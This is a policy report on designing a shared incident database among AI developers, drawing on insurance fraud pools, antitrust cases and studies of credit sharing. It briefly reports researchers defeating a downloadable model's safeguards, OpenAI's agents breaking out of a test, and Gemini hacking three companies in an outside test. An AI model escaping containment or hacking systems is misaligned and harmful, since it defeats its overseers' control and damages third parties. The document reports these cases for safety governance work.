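Designers of shared databases should not expect annotators to agree completely. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, refined AIAAIC's categories over nine rounds, in which volunteers made more than 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents. They still think alpha, a measure of agreement between annotators, will probably never reach 1 (complete agreement), partly because new uses of AI keep appearing. At the AIID, Paeth and colleagues similarly concluded that better definitions and examples reduce the differences between annotators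 but do not remove them.

Language models could do the sorting faster, but the results so far are uneven. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories of security risk, with an option for incidents that fitted none. The share of correct labels ranged from 93 per cent in the best categories to 13 per cent in the worst one, which covers attacks on the databases where AI systems look up information. Four frontier models tested later did not beat the researchers' baseline. On a separate set of 46 incidents curated by other experts, the method reproduced only 26 per cent of the original labels.

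Some of these errors occur because an incident can fit more than one category. For example, one category covers tricking a model into ignoring its instructions, and another covers exposing those instructions. An attacker may do both in a single attack, so a system that allows only one label would omit one of them. An operator could use models to suggest labels, but a person should check them before anyone publishes statistics or warns other members about a trend.

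### What the developer knows and what it suspects

Disagreement about labels does less harm if the record separates the facts from their interpretation. In the AIID's classification system for the technical causes of failures, annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential". They also record the passage that supports the label and their reasons for choosing it, so a later editor can upgrade or downgrade the label.

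A shared AI database should go further and attach a confidence level to every claim of fact. An invented misuse report might look like this:

| Claim | Confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The account used the model to write phishing messages on 3 March | Known | The developer's logs |
| The same person controls a second account | Suspected | Both accounts used one payment card |
| The account's owner is the attacker | Unknown | Somebody may have stolen the API key |

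Another developer could safely search for the methods in the first row. It would know to look for more evidence before acting on the second row, and not to accuse the owner at all.

The confidence level needs its own field, because people summarising a report can easily drop words such as "allegedly" and accidentally present an accusation as fact. Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to extract companies' responses from news articles, and had another model compare 375 of the extracts with their sources. About 87 per cent were faithful. Most of the others described the action correctly but dropped the source's hedging or the name of whoever made the claim.

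### Several ways to sort the same facts

Once the facts are separate, the database doesn't need a single official set of categories. Jiao and colleagues describe a weapons-detection system at a high school near Baltimore that mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, after which armed police handcuffed the student. The researchers classify the harm to the student as a loss of rights and freedoms, the harm to society as an erosion of due process, and the failure as one of reliability. They also note that nobody had to confirm the alert before the armed response.

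An engineer improving the detector would look for other reliability failures. A school would learn more from other cases where nobody checked an alert, and a civil rights lawyer would look for other wrongful detentions. A single list of categories would make at least one of these searches harder.

According to Sidhu and colleagues, conflicting definitions cause trouble because a definition determines what a company must report, whereas several taxonomies can coexist because people use them to answer different questions. Members of a shared database should therefore agree on one definition of the events they must file. The operator could also let engineers, regulators and researchers add their own labels to the same record, noting the taxonomy's name and version and who applied the label.

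Keeping the underlying facts of each incident also makes it easier to change the categories later. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of AI methods designed before transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, would now put most incidents under "other". An operator that has kept the facts can sort the old incidents again under new headings and compare them with recent ones.

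## Antitrust: the risks of collusion and of exclusion

A record detailed enough for analysts to reclassify years later may also contain clues to a company's plans. Pooling such records creates two opposite risks under antitrust law (called competition law in Europe). Competitors may use the data to coordinate prices or products, or they may withhold it from a newcomer that needs it to compete. Admitting more companies reduces the risk of exclusion but lets more rivals see one another's business, so an operator can't address both risks just by making the pool more open or more closed.

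### A fire insurance cartel and the exemption that followed

Many early American insurers set their prices together. Thompson (2006), in *Testimony of Mr. Kevin Thompson*, told a Senate committee on behalf of ISO that insurance cartels used to run "stamping offices" to enforce their rates, rules and policy wording. Federal antitrust law did not apply to them, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1869 that issuing an insurance policy was not interstate commerce.

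That changed with *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* (1944). The association's nearly 200 member companies dominated fire insurance in six southern states. Federal prosecutors accused them of collusion, for fixing premiums and agents' commissions, and of exclusion, for boycotting insurers that refused to join. According to the indictment, outsiders could not get reinsurance (the cover that insurers buy for their own risks), and agents who sold an outsider's policies lost the right to sell the members'. The Supreme Court ruled that insurance business across state lines is interstate commerce and let the prosecution go ahead.

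The states feared losing their power to regulate and tax insurers. Congress responded in 1945 with the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which exempts much of the insurance business from federal antitrust law, within limits:

- The exemption applies only as far as state law regulates the business, as the insurers' lawyers in a later case explain in *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California*.
- It does not protect boycotts, coercion or intimidation.
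- It covers the business of insurance, not everything an insurer does. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that an insurer's agreements with pharmacies over drug prices fell outside it.
- Since January 2021 it has no longer covered most of the business of health insurance.

AI developers have no comparable exemption. The 2015 cybersecurity law exempts some sharing of information about cybersecurity threats, but ordinary antitrust law applies to anything else they share.

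### The suit over ISO's policy forms

Years before it ran ClaimSearch, ISO was a defendant in the main case on the boycott exception. ISO wrote the standard policies for commercial general liability insurance, which covers businesses, public bodies and non-profits against claims for injury or damage. This cover became scarce and expensive in the 1980s. In 1988, California and other states sued, accusing insurers of causing the problem by conspiring to restrict cover. The insurers blamed lawsuits and costly court judgments.

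The US Supreme Court's *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. et al. v. California et al* (1993) lists the defendants as four American insurers, American and London reinsurers, a reinsurance broker and two trade associations, including ISO. According to LexPlug's *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California*, a summary for law students, Hartford Fire and other insurers wanted ISO to make its standard forms more restrictive. The states alleged that these insurers had persuaded reinsurers to refuse cover for policies with broader terms, which would force competitors to accept the narrower ones.

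ISO's data added to the pressure, because an insurer needs statistics on what its policy wording costs in claims. According to the complaint, most insurers could not afford to keep using a form once ISO stopped supplying data for it, so anyone who could influence ISO's choice of forms could also influence what its other users sold.

The Court had to decide what counts as a boycott. According to LexPlug's summary of the ruling, a group that refuses to deal except on certain terms is not necessarily engaged in a boycott, but it is if it withholds other business as leverage. For example, reinsurers that jointly refuse to cover pollution are negotiating over pollution cover. If they also refuse to reinsure a company's fire policies until it drops pollution from its liability policies, they are boycotting the company. The Court reversed the appeals court in part and sent the case back, so the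 insurance exemption did not end the suit.

The defendants settled for $36 million without admitting wrongdoing. Under the *Settlement Agreement* (1995), $21 million went to an institute to help public bodies manage their risks and $5.2 million to a database of those risks. Most of the rest paid legal costs, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). For five years, Aetna, Hartford, CIGNA, Allstate and General Re could not take part in ISO's decisions on general liability forms, but they could still sit on its committees, propose wording and comment on drafts.

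### How ISO changed hands

ISO's products and ownership both changed between 1989 and 1997. The evidence links only one of the changes directly to the lawsuit:

| Year | Change | Link to the suit |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | ISO stopped recommending prices and began publishing only expected claims costs | ISO presents it as part of its own development, though the suit was already under way |
| 1994 | Insurers gave up control of ISO's board | Part of the settlement |
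| 1997 | ISO became a for-profit company | ISO gave commercial reasons |

The 1989 change left insurers to do more of their own pricing. ISO had published advisory rates, which included an allowance for expenses and profit, but it now published "loss costs", which cover expected claims. Suppose past claims suggest a policy will cost $600 a year. If ISO recommended a price of $800, two insurers might both charge that. If it published only the $600, one might add 30 per cent and charge $780, while the other might add 40 per cent and charge $840. According to the *ISO 2007 Market Conduct Study* (2007), ISO's staff had also taken over decisions on rates from committees of insurers by 1989.

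The Los Angeles Times article *Insurers End Antitrust Suit for $36 Million* (1994) reports that the settlement terms included a new 11-member board for ISO, with seven members from outside the insurance industry. J. Robert Hunter, the Texas insurance commissioner, asked, "What's independent about a board selected by the insurers?" ISO's existing officials had chosen all the proposed directors, and some of the outsiders worked with the industry as agents or consultants.

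ISO's own accounts suggest that it may have had more choice in its restructuring. When it proposed becoming a for-profit company, the Insurance Services Office (1996) called the plan the latest step in its evolution from an "insurer-controlled rate bureau" and wrote that the conversion would make it more valuable to customers and maintain its leading position. It dated the transfer of control to 1995, a year later than Thompson does. The plan needed two-thirds of the eligible votes and received nearly 73 per cent. Independence from the insurers probably made the conversion easier, but that is an inference.

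After the conversion, insurers could elect only three of the 11 directors. Thompson also describes strict rules for user meetings. Nobody may discuss an insurer's rates or future policies, or what ISO's loss costs should be, and an ISO lawyer attends every panel. Insurers don't have to use anything ISO produces. By the time NICB's board agreed to hand over its claims databases to ISO, as ISO announced in 1997, ISO no longer belonged to insurers in the way it once had.

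An AI exchange could adopt most of these rules with little effort. The rule on voluntary use matters most, because an exchange will want to recommend safeguards. If its analysts advise developers to cut off internet access during hacking tests, each developer should decide for itself whether to do so. If developers instead agreed that none of them would sell agents with internet access, the public might be safer, but this would be an agreement between competitors about their products, and they would need a legal basis for it.

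### Tests for sharing market data

A shared system can help companies coordinate even if they never meet. British motor insurers used WhatIf? Private Motor, a tool from Experian that showed them the prices their competitors offered through brokers, including some that had not yet taken effect. An insurer that learns in advance of a rival's 10 per cent increase can raise its own prices too, when it might otherwise have kept them down to win customers.

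The Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's competition authority, warned in *Private motor insurance* that insurers could coordinate through a tool for exchanging prices. It closed the case in 2011 without deciding whether anyone had broken the law, after six insurers and two software companies agreed to limit these exchanges for five years. They could exchange prices less than six months old only if the data were anonymous, were combined from at least five insurers, and came from policies already on sale.

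The European Court of Justice dealt with shared records of individual customers in *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), a case about a Spanish register of borrowers. The Court held that such a register does not, in principle, restrict competition if:

- the market is not highly concentrated;
- lenders cannot use the register to identify one another;
- all lenders can join and use it without discrimination, in law and in practice.

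A register that fails one of these conditions is not automatically illegal. A court has to examine its actual effects, and can still allow it if the benefits are large enough and consumers receive a fair share. The register must benefit consumers as a whole, even if some borrowers are refused loans because of it. The Court also left the privacy of the data to data protection law.

An exchange among leading AI developers would have difficulty meeting all three conditions. Few companies train the most capable models, members could often guess who filed a report, and the Frontier Model Forum is closed to most developers. The exchange would therefore have to rely on its benefits and on the content of its records. The content is an advantage because a developer can hardly use a phishing group's email address to set the price of a chatbot, whereas a lender uses a borrower's history to set the terms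 of a loan.

American guidance is thinner than it used to be. For years, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described data exchanges among health-care providers that they would not normally challenge. To qualify, an exchange had to use data that was more than three months old and collected by an independent party. Each published figure had to combine data from at least five providers, with none supplying more than 25 per cent. The agencies withdrew those policies in 2023. In December 2024 they also withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors and referred companies to statutes and court decisions.

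In a more encouraging joint statement from 2014, the agencies explained that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust problems, because technical details about threats differ from prices and business plans. That reasoning fits misuse reports well, but failure reports only in part. Developers that want more certainty can ask the US Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. ISO requested one, and the department replied in its *Response To Insurance Services Office, Inc.'s Request For Business Review Letter*.

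### Who could search Insurance Link

The Irish privacy regulator criticised insurers for searching Insurance Link without good reason. The European Commission later took up the problem that some companies could not search it at all.

The Commission inspected the industry in 2017 and opened a formal case on 14 May 2019. It did not object to data sharing as such, according to *The next step in the battle for data*, an article by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills. A passage quoted in *Insurance Ireland*, a note by the law firm LK Shields, describes both antitrust risks: a data pool can put companies at a disadvantage, or it can let them learn their competitors' strategies. The Irish case concerned the first risk.

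On 18 June 2021, the Commission sent its objections to Insurance Ireland, the trade association that ran the database. The association's members covered 90 per cent of the Irish motor insurance market, according to The Irish Times' *EU accepts Insurance Ireland commitments to close cartel investigation* (2022). The Commission summarised its preliminary findings in an official notice, published in Polish as *Komunikat Komisji opublikowany na podstawie art. 27 ust. 4 rozporządzenia Rady (WE)* (2022).

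Since at least 2009, access to the database had depended on membership of Insurance Ireland. The Commission considered the admission rules unclear and arbitrarily applied. Some applicants faced long delays. At various times, the association excluded insurers based in other EU countries and agents who write policies on an insurer's behalf. Companies with access to the database could sometimes search the claims but not request more details through it.

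Two of the admission rules were especially difficult for newcomers. An applicant had to have been in business for at least a year, so a new insurer might have to operate without the data for its first year. An applicant for associate membership also needed the support of a full member, which could be a future competitor.

Exclusion put insurers at a disadvantage because their competitors used Insurance Link to assess new customers as well as to detect fraud. A newcomer that could not check a driver's claims history would price the risk less accurately and was more likely to attract drivers with claims to hide. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU charges Insurance Ireland over data* (2021) reports that Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said exclusion had "reduced Irish drivers' choice of motor insurance policies at competitive prices". Insurance Ireland replied that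 it had cooperated and that the objections were not a final decision.

It never accepted the Commission's view, but it offered to change its rules. The Commission consulted other companies in March and April 2022, obtained some amendments and made the commitments binding on 30 June. European Commission's *Antitrust* (2022) and the earlier notice describe them:

- Any insurer that does business in Ireland, or shows that it intends to, can use the database, and so can agents authorised to write policies or handle claims for one. None of them has to join Insurance Ireland.
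- The criteria are public and identical for Irish and foreign applicants.
- An independent application officer with experience in insurance decides within 20 working days. A refusal or a missed deadline leads to a review within another ten days.
- An applicant can then appeal to an independent oversight committee.
- Fees as a whole reflect the real cost of the system. Each user pays according to its use, and new users also pay a single joining fee.

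Insurance Ireland's board has a say only if the application officer refuses a company access. It must then either confirm the refusal or grant access itself. Competitors on the board therefore cannot keep a company out on their own. The appeal committee has five members, proposed by the finance ministry, an arbitrators' institute, a small-business association, the motor insurers' bureau and the state body that assesses injury claims.

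The commitments last ten years. A trustee monitors them and reports twice a year at first, then annually. If Insurance Ireland broke them, the Commission could fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover without proving a breach of antitrust law, as Digital Policy Alert's *Accepted commitments by Insurance Ireland regarding access conditions to data pooling system* explains.

Open access still required companies to contribute data. Under Insurance Ireland's *InsuranceLink Terms of Access Agreement* (2022), a user must enter every claim when a customer or third party makes it. Users may use the data only to detect and prevent fraud or to check what customers said when they applied for cover. Independent auditors can inspect a user's systems with seven business days' notice, at most once every six months. A user that breaks the rules can lose access if it does not fix the breach within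 14 days of a warning. A reciprocity rule is therefore compatible with fair access if every applicant can meet it.

Vestager later said that the way the database had been run made it "very difficult, if not impossible" to enter the market competitively, according to Business Post's *Insurance probe finds lobby group made it 'difficult, if not impossible'*. Ireland's own competition authority recommended a bigger change, moving Insurance Link from the lobby group, Insurance Ireland, to an independent body, according to Business Post's *Insurance Ireland could be stripped of key claims history database*. Under the 2022 terms, Insurance Ireland remained in charge, and a Verisk subsidiary ran the technology.

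### Which facts about AI are safe to share

The same AI incident record can include an attacker's address, which is harmless to competition, and the test date of an unreleased model, which is not. The operator should therefore set its rules field by field:

| Information | What a competitor could learn | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' addresses and web domains, jailbreak methods | Little beyond how to stop the attack | Share quickly |
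| Why a model failed and which control did not work | How to improve its own safeguards, and perhaps something about another developer's training | Share after analysts remove methods that readers don't need |
| Number of agent runs and share monitored | How fast a developer's business and computing capacity are growing | Send to the operator only, and publish combined figures later |
| Name and test date of an unreleased model | When the model may go on sale | Withhold until release, unless the danger is urgent |
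| Names of business customers | Whom to approach with an offer | Leave out, and notify the customers separately |
| Prices, planned capacity and release dates | How to coordinate | Never collect |

The number of agent runs is the hardest case, because the operator needs it to calculate failure rates, but competitors could use it to track a developer's activity. If they saw a developer's runs rise from 50,000 in July to 80,000 in August, they would know that its use of agents had grown by 60 per cent. The operator can hide the number of runs by publishing only the failure rate. If it also published the number of failures, competitors could calculate the runs. For example, a developer with 15 failures and a rate of three per 10,000 runs must have made 50,000 runs.

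Combined figures can also reveal a single company's data. If only two developers report a certain type of failure, each can subtract its own number from the total to find the other's. Requiring at least five contributors, as the British insurers had to, prevents this simple subtraction. But in a pool of six developers, the operator could then publish hardly anything about a failure that only three or four had seen.

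Five contributors may still not be enough if one is much larger than the rest. In the earlier example of uneven developers, one had 400 of the 500 cases and the others had 20 each. A small developer that saw the total could subtract its own 20 cases, assume that the other small developers had about as many, and estimate the large developer's cases almost exactly. The old American limit of 25 per cent per contributor would have prevented publication of the total. A broad range, such as "between 300 and 600 cases", would be less informative but safer.

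The Forum limits the use of shared information to safety and security. This rule is sensible, but an employee who reads that a competitor's new model failed a test in May can't forget it when planning a launch in June. The operator should also restrict who receives the information, so that security staff see the reports and people who set prices or plan products do not. It is much easier to check who opened a report than whether it influenced a later decision.

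### Sharing data on model copying

Model copying is harder to classify because the suspected offender is also a competitor. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing data on Chinese competitors that train on their models' answers. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) then described the companies' concern that the imitations could threaten national security.

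The security argument has some force. A copied model may have dangerous capabilities without the original's safeguards, and the original developer can't monitor how people use it. But even a safe copy would cost the three developers money if it did the same work at a lower price. They would have a commercial reason to stop it whether or not it was dangerous, so an antitrust authority would need to look at what they share and do.

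If one developer tells another which accounts are sending millions of suspiciously similar questions, and what the pattern looks like, the second can search its own logs for the same activity. Insurers do something similar. The exchange becomes riskier if the developers agree on how much any customer may buy, what to charge heavy users, or which companies none of them will serve. They would then be jointly setting the terms on which they sell, and a national security motive would not by itself make that legal.

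Joint decisions could also harm an innocent company. A small developer that compares its model with those of three larger developers may send each of them many test questions, which could look like copying. If the larger developers decide together to block it, a single mistake shuts it out of all three models, and it can't keep using the others while it explains itself to one, as it could if they decided separately. Each should therefore investigate and decide for itself, as it should after a match on a phishing account.

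*Hartford*'s distinction between refusing the business in dispute and refusing other business as leverage is useful here, although the Court was interpreting the insurance exemption. A developer that stops a suspected copier from using its model is refusing the business in dispute. If several developers that also sell cloud computing jointly refused to rent servers to the suspected copier until it gave in, they would be using other business as leverage, which looks much more like a boycott.

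The antitrust exemption in the 2015 cybersecurity law may not protect developers who share records about those who copy their models. Copying a model by asking it ordinary questions may break only the developer's terms of service, without harming the security of any computer system. The exemption is more likely to apply if the copiers also broke into accounts or stole credentials. To keep the safety purpose credible, developers could ask whether they would share the same record if the copier sold nothing and so did not compete with them.

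### When a closed membership becomes a problem

The Forum has only six members, and its admission rules favour large, established developers. That doesn't necessarily make it unlawful. Two American cases about private associations give a rough idea of when exclusion becomes unlawful.

In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court struck down rules of a news agency owned by its member newspapers. The rules let members make it very hard for a competing newspaper to join, and barred them from passing the agency's news to outsiders. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Court was more lenient towards a buying group that had expelled an office-supplies shop. It held that judges should not presume harm to competition unless such a group has market power or controls something that companies need to compete.

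The Forum's members together probably have considerable market power, but it is not clear that their shared records are essential. An Irish insurer needed claims histories to price its policies, whereas a developer can build and sell a model without the Forum's collection of jailbreaks. The position would change if the exchange became much more useful. Suppose members learn of a serious jailbreak on Monday and fix their models by Wednesday, while an outsider with the same weakness hears of it a month later. If this happened often, business customers would have good reason to buy only from members. The position would also change if governments or large customers began to require membership.

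Some of the Forum's admission criteria fit one kind of record better than another. Experience with frontier models is relevant to discussing how those models might help with biological weapons, but not to blocking a phishing domain. Asking for several years of funding is also hard to justify for phishing records, much like Insurance Ireland's demand for a year in business. An exchange could keep its strict criteria for the most dangerous information and open the rest to any developer that contributes and follows the rules.

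Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often can't see how people use their models. A rule that admits only companies with account records would therefore exclude them, even though it formally applied to everyone equally. The test in *Asnef-Equifax* covers discrimination in practice as well as in law. These developers need a different way to contribute, and could submit test results, newly discovered jailbreaks and reports from users. They may also need warnings more than other developers do, because they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

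Security can justify refusing some applicants, including foreign ones. A working method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon is dangerous to share with anyone who can't protect it. A company that members suspect of copying their models could avoid being caught if it learned how they detect copying. Sanctions or export controls may also forbid some exchanges. Each of these reasons concerns a particular type of record and a particular applicant or legal ban, rather than foreign developers in general.

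A refusal to share information should cover only what the reason for it justifies withholding. A developer with poor security might be denied material on biological risks but could still get a list of phishing domains, which the attackers already know. A developer suspected of copying could still get an urgent warning that its model is being used to attack a hospital. Refusing a small European company everything because its model is not yet good enough to count as frontier would be much harder to defend.

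Insurance Ireland's commitments offer a workable procedure for admissions. An independent officer would apply published criteria within a fixed time, the members' board could overturn a refusal but not an admission, and a refused developer could appeal to people who don't work for its competitors. In security cases, the evidence may be classified or may reveal how members detect attacks, so at least one person on the appeal body should have clearance to read it and the power to reject it. The applicant could then receive a short summary of the reasons, even if it can't see all the evidence.

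## Whether pooled records reduce fraud

Fair admissions, privacy safeguards and legal protection take a lot of work, and the pool they support might not prevent much harm. American insurers began pooling records in 1912, but there is little independent evidence on how much fraud this prevents, and no published study appears to isolate the effect of a claims database. The nearest evidence comes from research on state anti-fraud laws and on lenders that share credit records.

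### Why arrests and savings are weak evidence

Fraud bureaus usually report their referrals, investigations and arrests. These figures measure a bureau's activity, and they can rise while fraud falls. Suppose fraudsters file 1,000 false claims a year and insurers catch 100 of them (10 per cent). A new database raises the share caught to 20 per cent and deters a quarter of the false claims. Insurers now catch 150 of 750 false claims and pay 600 instead of 900. Detected fraud has risen by half, although total fraud has fallen by a quarter. Conversely, if a bureau lost half its staff, arrests could fall while fraud rose.

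Referrals also depend on local habits. Hoyt, Mustard and Powell (2004), in *The Effectiveness of State Legislation in Mitigating Moral Hazard*, report that state fraud bureaus received from 105 referrals, in Connecticut, to 22,598, in California. California had about ten times as many people as Connecticut but more than 200 times as many referrals, and fraud is unlikely to explain the difference. Convictions are no better a measure of fraud, because they leave out everyone who gets away with it.

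To calculate how much a database saves, its operator has to estimate what insurers would have paid without it. The woman in ISO's example, who had 12 earlier injury claims, had demanded $200,000, and the insurer had offered a settlement. An operator could record a saving of $200,000, but the settlement is probably a better guide to what the insurer would have paid. A suspicious adjuster might also have refused the claim without a match. If an honest claimant gives up after months of questions, that unpaid claim also looks like a saving.

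There is also no reliable total for fraud losses to compare the savings with. Hoyt and colleagues cite an industry coalition's estimate that fraud costs Americans as much as $85 billion a year, but they write that no direct measure of fraud is available. Most savings figures come from operators, which want members to stay, or from vendors, which want new customers.

### Which state laws seemed to help

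Hoyt and colleagues avoided these counts in a 2006 study in the Journal of Law and Economics. They divided what car insurers paid for injuries by what they paid for property damage. People can exaggerate whiplash more easily than a dented door, so a high ratio may indicate fraud. On average, insurers paid $2.82 for injuries for every dollar they paid for property damage.

The study covers all 50 states from 1988 to 1999, when 43 of them passed a total of 124 anti-fraud laws. It adjusts for lasting differences between states, national changes from year to year, and factors such as unemployment and limits on lawsuits. The table shows how fast the ratio was changing each year before and after a state passed each type of law.

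| Law | Yearly change before | Yearly change after | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers must investigate fraud, usually through a special unit | +0.048 | –0.074 | Less fraud |
| Prosecutors must report convicted professionals to licensing bodies | –0.043 | –0.132 | Less fraud |
| Insurance fraud is a felony | +0.012 | –0.018 | Less fraud |
| Insurers must report suspected fraud to the authorities | –0.071 | –0.022 | More fraud |
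| The state must set up a fraud bureau | –0.008 | +0.022 | Not statistically significant |
| Forms must carry a fraud warning | –0.007 | –0.036 | Not statistically significant |

The investigation laws have the largest effect, a difference of 0.122 a year, or about 4 per cent of the average ratio. But when the researchers simply compared the average ratio before and after each law, only the felony and licensing laws had a significant effect. Those two therefore pass both tests, though the table provides weaker evidence for them, and only seven states had a licensing law by 1999.

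The mandatory reporting result is awkward for anyone who wants AI developers to report more. Hoyt and colleagues suggest that insurers may have handed cases to the state instead of pursuing them, and that the state was less effective. But the ratio was already falling quickly in states that passed these laws, and the decline may simply have slowed, as fast declines tend to. Still, a developer that has filed a report should not treat its own investigation as finished.

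A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Connecticut's ratio rose by 48 per cent from 1988 to 1991, then fell by 45 per cent after the state created a fraud bureau in 1992, but the national ratio also fell by more than 36 per cent between 1992 and 1999. In Massachusetts, Derrig and Tennyson (2011) found that unusually high insurance costs moved closer to those of other states in the 1990s, after the state reformed insurance in 1989 and created a fraud bureau in 1991. The two changes came too close together to tell which one helped.

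An average across states may also hide some good bureaus. In 2000, their budgets ranged from $0.06 per resident in South Carolina to $3.07 in New Jersey, and the researchers lacked the data to account for this. They also did not test immunity laws, because many states had passed them before 1988. Above all, none of the six laws gave insurers access to one another's claims. The findings on investigation units suggest only that a match is more useful if somebody has the time and skill to follow it up.

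### What happened when lenders joined an exchange

Credit records offer a better test of pooling itself, because lenders often join an exchange at different times. Researchers can compare how a lender's results change after it joins with results over the same period at lenders that have not yet joined. *Sharing information in the credit market* (Doblas-Madrid and Minetti, 2013) used this method with contracts from an American credit bureau and found fewer late payments and defaults after lenders gained access, especially among firms that outsiders knew little about.

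Sutherland (2015), in *The Effect of Borrower Information Sharing on Delinquencies*, studied PayNet, an exchange for business equipment loans and leases that has a reciprocity rule and hides the lenders' names. His sample covers 218 lenders and 20,000 borrowers. A lender's contracts ran an average of 6.1 days late in the year before it joined, and the delay fell by 14.9 per cent in the year after. The fall was 18.3 per cent when comparing the two years before joining with the two years after. The share of borrowers more than 90 days late also fell by 1.2 percentage points, from 5.2 per cent.

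Borrowers in Sutherland's study seem to have paid more promptly once other lenders could see their records. Sutherland followed the same borrowers at the same lenders, so the improvement did not come just from lenders turning away bad applicants. By contrast, *Credit Information Systems in Less Developed Countries* (2007) looked at the effect of better screening in Guatemala, where a small-loans lender introduced a credit bureau one branch at a time. Arrears fell by 1 to 3 percentage points in the six months after each branch gained access.

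These are real gains, but lenders choose when to join, and Sutherland warns that some may have hired more loan officers or improved their computer systems at the same time. Fraudsters also have much less to lose from a bad record than borrowers do. A business wants to borrow again under its own name, but someone who stages crashes under other people's names, or opens AI accounts with stolen details, may simply get new details.

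The one comparable study in insurance concerns prices, as Cohen's Israeli study did. Dionne and Liu (2021), in *Effects of Insurance Incentives on Road Safety*, compared a Chinese city where all insurers began to base prices on past claims and traffic violations with a city where they did not. The change made insured drivers more careful. This suggests that people respond when a bad record follows them to every insurer, but it does not show that they would also claim more honestly.

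Researchers could have tested a claims database in a similar way. Britain's CUE grew unevenly, so they might have compared insurers that joined early with those that joined late. It is too late to do this well with ClaimSearch because almost every American insurer now participates.

### When fraudsters leave the pool

A pool can also look more successful than it is because some fraudsters move to insurers outside it. Suppose the members report 100 fewer frauds, but 70 of those frauds are now committed against outside insurers. Fraud across the market has fallen by only 30.

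There is some evidence that risky borrowers move to new lenders when records are shared. Beck, Behr and de Freitas Oliveira, in *Information Sharing, Access to Finance, Loan Contract Design, and the Labor Market*, studied Brazil's public credit registry after a change in its reporting threshold brought in more firms. They found that risky firms new to the registry borrowed more, mostly from banks they had not used before. Risky borrowers then defaulted less on their existing lenders but more on their new ones. The study covered lending rather than fraud, and the new banks may have knowingly accepted the risk. But looking only at the existing lenders would have overestimated the benefit of sharing records.

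AI users can stay out of pooled records by downloading a model and running it privately, which leaves no account records. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring and banning users require control over access to the model.

How much this weakens misuse sharing depends on what attackers give up by leaving. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of today's best downloadable one. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, and 177 days for the best American one, Amazon's Ergo. Those figures measure general ability, and the gap in hacking seems wider. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it at six to seven months for GLM-5.3,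 another Chinese model. AISI had earlier measured four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

A model from last year is good enough for phishing messages or propaganda, so a shared record can inconvenience a determined propagandist but can't keep them from getting such a model. Sharing is more useful against attackers who need the newest hacking abilities, because it might keep those abilities from them for about half a year. This delay remains useful because closed models keep improving. If developers take three months to act on a match, however, they lose half of that time.

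Even the older abilities are dangerous. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two other downloadable models.

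Price is another reason to leave. AISI calculated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But these prices are for access through each model's own developer, which would have a record of the account. Running a large model privately takes suitable hardware and some skill, so many users will rent access from a hosting company instead. An AI pool should therefore admit hosting companies as well as developers.

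Some attackers use both models they run themselves and hosted ones such as ChatGPT. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose wider campaign ran models on its own computers, still came back to ChatGPT to edit status reports. A pool can catch people like this when they return. Such cases don't show that most attackers come back, because the developers that publish them cannot see the attackers who never do.

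This problem affects failure reports much less. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, the evidence was on OpenAI's own systems, and no outsider could remove it by switching to another model. The lessons about isolating tests and responding to alerts are useful to anyone who runs agents, including those built on downloaded models. But a developer could keep its worst failures out of the pool by having a contractor run the risky tests. The duty to report should therefore cover tests that others run on a developer's models, such as the outside laboratory's test in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies.

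### What the Forum has published about its first year

The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement could have produced the first evidence on whether pooling works for AI. In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Forum says the sharing supported its members' efforts to make their models safer, but it gives no totals. It also says its systems kept the exchange confidential and within antitrust law.

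That account describes activity, and it comes from an organisation that its members fund. The update gives no example of a member changing a safeguard because of a shared record. It also leaves out how quickly members responded, how many warnings proved correct and how often recipients already knew about the problem. In June, Meserole still referred Congress to the February update for details of the Forum's sharing.

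Some secrecy is justified, since a list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But attackers would learn very little from the typical time between a warning and a repair. Publishing this time as a broad range would be enough, and would also protect each member's figures.

### Measures an AI pool could report from the start

A new pool can record the following from its first day, because each measure depends on events in its own system:

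| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Time to a second developer's action | Days from the first report until another developer restricts an account, fixes a weakness or decides to do nothing; give the median and the slowest tenth |
| Share of matches confirmed | Matches that the recipient confirms from its own logs, divided by all matches sent |
| Share of matches that were useful | Confirmed matches that the recipient had not already found, divided by all matches sent |
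| Harm from wrong matches | Accounts that developers restricted after a match and later restored, and how long this took |
| Use of failure reports | Developers that tested for the reported weakness, how many had it, and how long they took to fix it |

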